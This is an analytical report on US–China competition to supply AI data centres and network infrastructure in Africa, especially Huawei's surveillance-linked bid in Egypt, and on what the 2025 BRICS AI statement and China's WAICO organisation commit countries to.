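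The data centres Huawei has offered to build in Egypt would serve the military, surveillance and other parts of government, according to *Huawei offers to build AI centres in Egypt* (2026), an account of the Bloomberg report in the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. Huawei's partner in the bid is iFlytek, a Chinese AI company that, like Huawei, has been on the US Entity List since 2019. They offered to recognise vehicles and people with the help of a national population database, and to combine the results in a panoramic view of a city on one screen. A slide in their 102-page presentation showed the badge of China's Ministry of Public Security among examples of how the video technology was used.

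These details come from documents that Bloomberg saw, and most later coverage relies on its report. Huawei declined to comment, and Egypt's foreign ministry did not answer questions. The documents show what Huawei proposed, but not which parts Egypt wanted.

Huawei's chips are cheaper than American ones and may be easier for Egypt to get, Alhurra noted, because American restrictions limit the country's access to some advanced technology. Nvidia chips for Egypt have needed a US licence since 2023. Huawei's Ascend chips don't need a US licence to leave China, but Egypt would have to consider the American warning of May 2025 about using them. It is unclear from Al-Eqtisadiah's account whether American officials repeated that warning in Cairo.

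When the Trump administration learned of Huawei's bid, the State Department approached Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft about a rival offer. It may have been the first time the United States and China had competed directly for a government AI data centre. American officials did not say whether their offer would exclude policing or military work. They could require that exclusion through the export licence, and leaving it out would weaken their objection to Huawei's bid.

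Xi Jinping arrived in Cairo on 1 September. He and President Abdel Fattah al-Sissi promised to cooperate more on AI but signed no agreement on it, according to an AFP report published by Estado de Minas as *Egito pretende construir centro de dados de IA de US$ 1 bilhão* (2026). A week later, Vodafone Business, Cassava Technologies and the Egyptian company Elsewedy Electric signed agreements for a data centre using Nvidia technology. In *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (2026), written for the US government-funded outlet Alhurra, Lee treated this as an American win.

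The Vodafone and Cassava project uses American chips, but Vodafone is British and Cassava is a pan-African company founded by the Zimbabwean entrepreneur Strive Masiyiwa. The project is separate from the Egyptian government's tender, and AMD and Microsoft have no announced part in it. Egypt had not announced a winner by early December 2026. It could still buy from both sides, with Nvidia chips for business customers and Huawei chips for the police and army.

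The Nvidia project also looks less solid because its budget is small for its planned capacity. The partners plan to spend US$200 million on an initial 20 MW over three years, and about US$1 billion to reach 200 MW. Epoch AI's cost estimate for Nusajaya is equivalent to about US$38 million per MW, including chips. At that price, US$1 billion would pay for about 26 MW. Either customers will supply most of the chips or the project will need far more money. Williams found no reported construction milestones or customer contracts as of 7 November.

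Egypt kept talking to other American suppliers. In September its communications ministry was preparing a memorandum of understanding with Nvidia on computing and digital skills, according to Whitehead (2026) in *Egypt and NVIDIA Prepare AI Cooperation MoU Covering Compute, Skills and Startups*. The minister also discussed another data centre and AI hub with an American consortium, according to Telecompaper's *Egypt meets Heka Data and US consortium over integrated data centre*. These talks don't commit Egypt to buy anything, and having several bidders should help it negotiate.

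### The other American offers

The United States has started to use state loans in a similar way to China. In September 2026 its Export-Import Bank was due to announce a loan of nearly US$100 million to Africell, an American-owned mobile operator with 15 million customers in Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Gambia and Sierra Leone. The Straits Times reported that the money was for network technology from American and allied suppliers. The allied suppliers could include Nokia and Ericsson, the European companies that are the main Western makers of mobile network equipment.

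Africell received US$100 million from an American development lender in 2018 and has bought equipment from Dell, HP, Oracle and Nokia for a data centre in Angola. But it is a modest competitor to Huawei, which supplies operators across the continent. A loan to Africell can keep Huawei out of some contracts in the four countries where Africell operates, without changing what other operators buy.

The US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), which invests in poorer countries, announced a large investment in African digital networks in November 2026. *US-China battle for African connectivity comes to Cape Town* (Schutters, 2026) describes development finance as becoming a primary tool of American commercial diplomacy on the continent. In 2024, the DFC joined Google and a Finnish state fund in buying a stake in Cassava, so the nominally private Nvidia projects are partly backed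 by American public money.

These projects can move slowly. Cassava announced in March 2025 that it would have Nvidia computing power running in South Africa by June, then expand to Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. Williams reports that deployment in South Africa began only in March 2026.

The Kenyan project has gone worse. In May 2024 Microsoft and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, announced a US$1 billion investment package that included a geothermal-powered data centre at Olkaria. The Biden administration presented it as a model of American AI diplomacy in Africa, but by August 2026 Al-Eqtisadiah described the project as stalled. One likely reason is its size. The data centre was planned to start at 100 MW and eventually reach 1,000 MW, in a country whose peak electricity demand is roughly 2,300 MW.

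| Project | Type of money | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Amazon and Google cloud sites, South Africa | Private | Operating |
| Cassava's Nvidia computing, South Africa | Private, with DFC as a shareholder | Deployment began in March 2026 |
| Africell network equipment, four countries | US state loan | Financing announced |
| DFC investment in networks | US development finance | Announced |
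| Cassava, Vodafone and Elsewedy, Egypt | Private | Agreements signed, no construction reported |
| Microsoft and G42, Kenya | Private | Stalled |

China's main advantage in Africa is that its projects get built. A state loan lets the contractor start before it has found customers, whereas Microsoft or Cassava needs some assurance that people will pay for the computing power. Waiting for this assurance slows the American projects, but it protects African taxpayers from paying for an empty data centre.

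### Surveillance and access to data

The Human Rights Foundation objects that Huawei's bid would help Egypt's authoritarian government watch its population and find dissidents. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei employees had helped security officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, including by getting into the encrypted messages of the Ugandan opposition leader Bobi Wine. Huawei denied it. The newspaper did not find that Huawei's executives in China had ordered or known about the work, or that it depended on any special feature of Huawei's equipment.

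The usual reply is that African governments decide what to do with the technology. Bulelani Jili, a South African scholar of Chinese surveillance technology, has argued that it spread partly because of local demand for policing tools, along with Chinese finance and marketing. Iginio Gagliardone of the University of the Witwatersrand similarly found that China had mostly supported African governments' own plans for the internet rather than imposing a single Chinese model. Governments can also buy from other countries, and researchers at the Institute of Development Studies in Britain traced surveillance technology in five African countries to American, European and Israeli suppliers as well as Chinese ones.

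In the most useful test, the American political scientists Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter compared countries that received Huawei projects between 2000 and 2017. They found that digital repression grew afterwards in autocracies, but found no such effect in democracies. This supports part of each argument. Huawei's equipment seems to make repression easier, but only where the government already wants it. Egypt is an autocracy and the bid explicitly includes surveillance, so HRF's objection is much stronger there than it would be against a Huawei data centre in Senegal.

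A government may also lose control of data it never meant to share. In 2018 Le Monde reported that computers at the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. China had built the headquarters, and Huawei had helped equip it. China and Huawei denied the report, and African Union officials publicly dismissed it. The allegation is unproven, but it is specific enough that a government buying a Chinese system should monitor the data leaving its network.

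Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid legal order can make a US cloud provider hand over data it controls, even if the servers are in Johannesburg. The provider can challenge some orders, and an American judge can review them. China's intelligence law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work, with much less independent oversight. The difference in oversight is significant, but an African ministry has little say in either system.

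The risk also depends on who runs the servers. If a ministry rents public cloud services from Microsoft or Huawei, the company holds the data and its home government may be able to demand it. At Diamniadio, a Senegalese agency operates the centre, so a foreign government cannot simply order a cloud provider to hand over the files. The remaining danger is hidden access through the equipment, its updates or the engineers who maintain it. Encryption with keys that only the ministry holds would reduce both risks, though data is hard to keep encrypted while a system is processing it.

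### Which layers are costly to switch

Adeli (2026) argues in *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* that a supplier of AI chips may also end up providing the software, security, maintenance and future hardware, and that a government could depend on this whole system for years. This is plausible, but some parts of the system are much harder to replace than others.

Buildings, power connections and most cooling equipment can serve another supplier's servers after some changes. Mobile networks are much harder to switch. Early 5G networks rely on the existing 4G network, and 4G and 5G equipment from different makers often works poorly together, so an operator that bought Huawei's 4G has a good reason to buy its 5G too. Replacing equipment can also be expensive. When the United States paid small, mostly rural operators to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment, their approved costs came to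 nearly US$5 billion.

African operators have still changed suppliers. In 2014 Ethiopia gave Ericsson part of a network contract it had awarded to ZTE, after a dispute over the cost of upgrading equipment already in place. The upgrade bill shows how an early purchase raises later costs, but Ethiopia could switch because it had more than one possible supplier. A ministry leaving any cloud provider, whether Amazon or Huawei, can copy its files fairly easily but must rewrite software that depends on that provider's own databases and tools.

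AI chips are moderately hard to replace. Developers write most AI software for Nvidia's CUDA programming system, so moving a model to Huawei's Ascend chips takes work, and moving it back takes more if engineers have since tuned it for Huawei's tools. But the chips become outdated within several years, so owners regularly have a chance to change supplier. A complete switch is possible, as G42 showed when it removed Huawei equipment while moving towards its partnership with Microsoft, but G42 had far more money than most African governments. A country that bought its system with a Chinese loan would still have to repay the loan after removing the equipment.

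The population database and the surveillance system would probably be the hardest parts of the Egyptian bid to replace. Officials cannot turn off a civil registry for a year while a new contractor rebuilds it, and police would build their procedures around the surveillance software. Egypt could make replacement easier by demanding standard data formats, full documentation and the right to bring in another maintenance company. It has the most leverage to get these terms now, before it chooses a winner.

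Many African leaders worry more about having too few suppliers than about choosing the wrong one. In 2019 Cyril Ramaphosa, South Africa's president, defended Huawei's role in 5G and said his country could not let the US–China dispute hold back its economy. Folashadé Soulé, a scholar of Africa's international relations who has interviewed African officials about digital deals, argues that they look for several partners and need stronger negotiating teams to get good terms from any of them. In its 2024 AI strategy, the African Union asks for more computing infrastructure, local skills and African data. A foreign supplier can deliver the infrastructure in a year, as Huawei has offered to do in Egypt, but skills and data depend much more on what governments write into the contract and pay for afterwards.

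## What the BRICS statements on AI commit their signatories to

Egypt, Ethiopia and South Africa also seek better access to AI through diplomacy, as members of BRICS. The group takes its name from Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. It has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat and works by consensus, so its declarations are political promises rather than law.

On 6 July 2025, at their summit in Rio de Janeiro, the BRICS leaders issued a separate statement on the global governance of AI. They called its contents guidelines, limited them to non-military uses, and left governments to apply them through their own laws or international frameworks.

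### What the leaders asked for in Rio

The leaders wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, and wrote that countries must avoid fragmented and duplicate efforts "at all costs". They also promised to work towards a common position on two planned UN bodies, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel, and to secure developing countries a real role in both.

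The signatories also strongly defended national sovereignty, saying that every country has the right to write its own AI rules, build its own capacity and protect its data. They set no minimum standard for those rules, so China's censorship requirements for chatbots and Brazil's draft AI law, which is built around individual rights, are both compatible with the statement.

The leaders backed cooperation to ease access to AI and its "critical components" and to remove barriers to finance. They did not mention chips or computing power in the statement. They did call robust infrastructure a prerequisite for using AI, but they left the gap between countries to be closed by domestic measures, with help from development banks. In the summit's main text, BRICS's *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025), they condemned unilateral sanctions for, among other things, deepening the digital divide. US export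 controls are an obvious target of such language. But China restricts exports too, and three months before the summit it began requiring licences to export several rare earths that electronics manufacturers need.

Brazil's state news agency headlined its report on the statement *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI* (Cardoso, 2025). The commitment is weaker than the headline suggests, because the leaders only encouraged open-source development "in line with national policies and priorities". They also asked for copyright protection against unauthorised use by AI developers, and for fair payment. Promoting open-source AI can conflict with protecting copyright, for example when a company trains a model on books without permission and then gives the model away.

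The leaders wanted developing countries to have secure access to good datasets, subject to laws on privacy, intellectual property and national security. Their safety recommendations include human supervision, independent audits for bias, and systems designed to prevent fraud and cyberattacks, but no tests that a dangerous model would have to pass. Even the paragraph on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most tasks, is mostly about economics. The leaders warned that a few owners could use such AI to create new forms of dependence.

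The guidelines cover only non-military uses, so they would not apply to the army work included in Huawei's bid for government data centres in Egypt. They would apply to the police systems, but they contain no specific restriction on face recognition or surveillance.

The signatories accepted no binding duties or deadlines and pledged no money. The statement does not name a rival or a preferred supplier, so buying Nvidia chips would not breach it.

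### Who belongs to BRICS and who joined China's AI organisation

BRICS had ten active members in 2025: the original five plus Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). BRICS also lists Saudi Arabia, which has never publicly confirmed that it joined. Another ten countries are partners, a looser status that lets them attend some meetings. The Rio statement was issued in the name of the members' leaders, so its soft promises commit partners such as Malaysia and Thailand even less than they commit members.

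The argument that BRICS serves China's aims rests partly on Premier Li Qiang's proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) based in Shanghai, which he made on 26 July 2025, twenty days after the Rio statement. Li warned delegates of an emerging AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. The table compares BRICS with the 37 WAICO members listed in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese technical standards.

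| BRICS status | Joined WAICO | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Member | Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Russia, South Africa | Egypt, India, UAE |
| Partner | Belarus, Cuba, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Uzbekistan, Vietnam | Bolivia, Nigeria, Thailand, Uganda |

Kenya and Senegal joined too, although neither belongs to BRICS. Singapore is in neither group.

### The case that the text serves China

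China had promoted similar ideas well before Rio. SESEC traces WAICO to China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which emphasised national sovereignty and a leading role for the UN, both prominent in the Rio statement. Open source also suits China, because its companies make the best open-weight models.

Xi Jinping told the 2024 BRICS summit in Kazan that China had opened a China–BRICS centre for AI development and cooperation. On the day Li proposed WAICO, China published a 13-point action plan on AI governance. The plan's positions on the UN, open source and help for developing countries are much like those in the Rio statement, but the plan also calls for building data centres and computing capacity faster, and Chinese companies can sell both.

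WAICO will have a council to take decisions and a secretariat to carry them out. Its planned work includes training, support for the UN and, most relevant to AI infrastructure, matching supply with demand. A Shanghai-based body that introduces governments to suppliers could easily favour Chinese companies. SESEC compares the organisation with the Belt and Road Initiative and considers it an open question whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards.

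The new organisation, WAICO, also seems hard to reconcile with the Rio warning about duplication. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), citing the Chinese business outlet Caixin, describes it as a push to shape governance outside the UN system. But Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing on 16 July 2026 and called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative. Governments that sign can therefore reasonably say they are not abandoning the UN.

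Signing has also required little of them so far. In November 2026 China became the first of 38 founding members to approve the founding agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), and the organisation was not yet fully operational. Xi's most concrete offer at the launch was 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, or about 1,000 a year, shared among far more countries than BRICS has members.

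### The case that it is a demand for a voice

The Rio statement reflects priorities of Brazil and India as well as China. Its passage on paying copyright holders resembles the AI bill that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024. The leaders also endorsed digital public infrastructure, such as shared identity and payment systems, which India has long promoted. President Lula of Brazil, the host, presented the statement as a demand for fair and inclusive governance, as D'Auria reported for the Brazilian chairmanship's website.

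The general language about fairness is not distinctively Chinese either. At an AI summit in India in February 2026, 86 countries, including the United States, China and the UAE, endorsed a declaration that the benefits of AI must be shared equitably (The National, 2026). According to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), the declaration contained no concrete commitments. Because the United States also endorsed this language, similar wording in the Rio statement is weak evidence that any signatory had aligned with China.

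The purchases and agreements India, Brazil and the UAE have made are better evidence. In October 2025, three months after the Rio summit, Google announced a US$15 billion AI data centre hub in Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast, with the Indian companies Adani and Airtel. India had already kept Huawei and ZTE out of its 5G networks. It is more relaxed about Chinese models. In January 2025 its technology minister said India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers, keeping the data in the country.

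Brazil's national scientific computing laboratory expanded its Santos Dumont supercomputer with a French-built system that uses Nvidia and AMD processors. Brazil also welcomes Chinese customers. In December 2025 TikTok announced a data centre in the north-eastern state of Ceará, worth more than R$200 billion. Like Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, Brazil has needed American licences for most new advanced chips since November 2026. This requirement could complicate such projects.

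The UAE has tied itself most closely to American suppliers. In May 2025 it agreed with the United States on a 5,000 MW AI campus in Abu Dhabi, more than four times Johor's live capacity in August 2026. G42 is building the first 1,000 MW for OpenAI and Oracle, with Nvidia chips. Two months after agreeing to the campus, the UAE joined the other BRICS members in warning about technological dependence. By July 2026 Washington had relaxed its chip controls for the UAE after Emirati support in the Iran conflict, according to a headline listed with MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Iran is also a BRICS member.

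The three cases show that a country can sign the Rio statement and still rely on American technology. They do not explain why each government signed. India and the UAE, which have the largest American projects of the three, did not join WAICO, while Brazil did.

The official reason for the new American licence requirement, the risk that chips will be diverted, fits the list of five countries better than punishment for joining Chinese institutions such as WAICO. Four of the five are BRICS members or partners, and three of those have joined WAICO. Thailand, the fourth, has not joined, and Singapore belongs to neither group.

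### Washington's reaction in July 2025

On the day the leaders published the Rio declaration, President Trump threatened an extra 10% tariff on any country that aligned with what he called the anti-American policies of BRICS. In January he had threatened 100% tariffs over plans to replace the dollar (Orain, 2025). The AI statement probably had little to do with the July threat. In the main declaration, the leaders criticised unilateral tariffs and condemned the recent military strikes on Iran, without naming the United States in either passage.

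Several governments rejected the anti-American label. Malaysia said its economic policy was independent and not focused on ideological alignment. Indonesia's chief economic minister, Airlangga Hartarto, was due to go straight from the summit to tariff talks in Washington. A year later, Hartarto signed the WAICO agreement for Indonesia, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

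Trump did not impose a general tariff on BRICS members in the months after the threat. He raised tariffs steeply on Brazil and India that summer, but cited the prosecution of Brazil's former president, Jair Bolsonaro, and India's purchases of Russian oil.

Washington's AI policy was a more direct answer to the Rio statement, whether or not officials intended it as one. On 23 July the White House published an action plan that offered American chips, models and software to countries willing to join an American AI alliance, a more open appeal to take sides than the BRICS leaders had made. The plan also included instructions for officials to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. In September Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised global governance of AI.

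### What India's chairmanship produced

NDTV (2026) reported that the BRICS foreign ministers' document of May 2026 committed members to implementing the Rio statement on AI. India issued the document as a chair's statement because the members disagreed over the Iran war and could not agree on a joint communiqué. Either way, members have little to implement, because the Rio statement's guidelines set no duties or deadlines.

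Xi made a more specific proposal at the New Delhi summit in September. He proposed a BRICS community for open-source AI, with cooperation on large language models, seminars and training courses, according to BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's *Xi pitches AI vision at BRICS summit as China competes with U.S*, a summary of a Japan Times report. He also invited the other members to join WAICO. The summit's joint declaration did not explicitly endorse either idea. *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (Zhang, 2026) reported that the leaders called for international cooperation to make AI accessible, safe, inclusive and reliable, and recognised its "immense opportunities" for growth.

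India had reason to keep the wording general. It is not a member of WAICO, and before the summit Chatham House's *The India–China reset will continue at the BRICS summit* (2026) predicted that India and China would keep disagreeing about the purpose of BRICS. China, Russia and Iran want it to counter Western influence, while India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, insists that it is not against anyone.

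The leaders counted more than 400 meetings in thirty Indian cities during the year (El Ciudadano, *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)*, 2026), but there were few practical results for AI. They welcomed a network of start-up incubators and agreed to keep considering a start-up innovation fund, neither of which is specifically for AI. By early December 2026, there was no sign of a BRICS fund for AI or a computing centre that members could share.

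The UN General Assembly met one of the Rio leaders' requests in August 2025, when it created the Global Dialogue and the scientific panel. BRICS can claim only part of the credit, because UN members had agreed in September 2024 to set up both bodies. At a UN dialogue in July 2026, American officials argued that heavy regulation would stifle progress, while Chinese officials promoted cheap open-source models as a public good, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

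IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026) reports that representatives of the BRICS parliaments called again in October 2026 for equitable access to AI for the Global South. China takes over the chairmanship in 2027 and can put the open-source community back on the agenda, but it will still need India's agreement to make the community a BRICS project.
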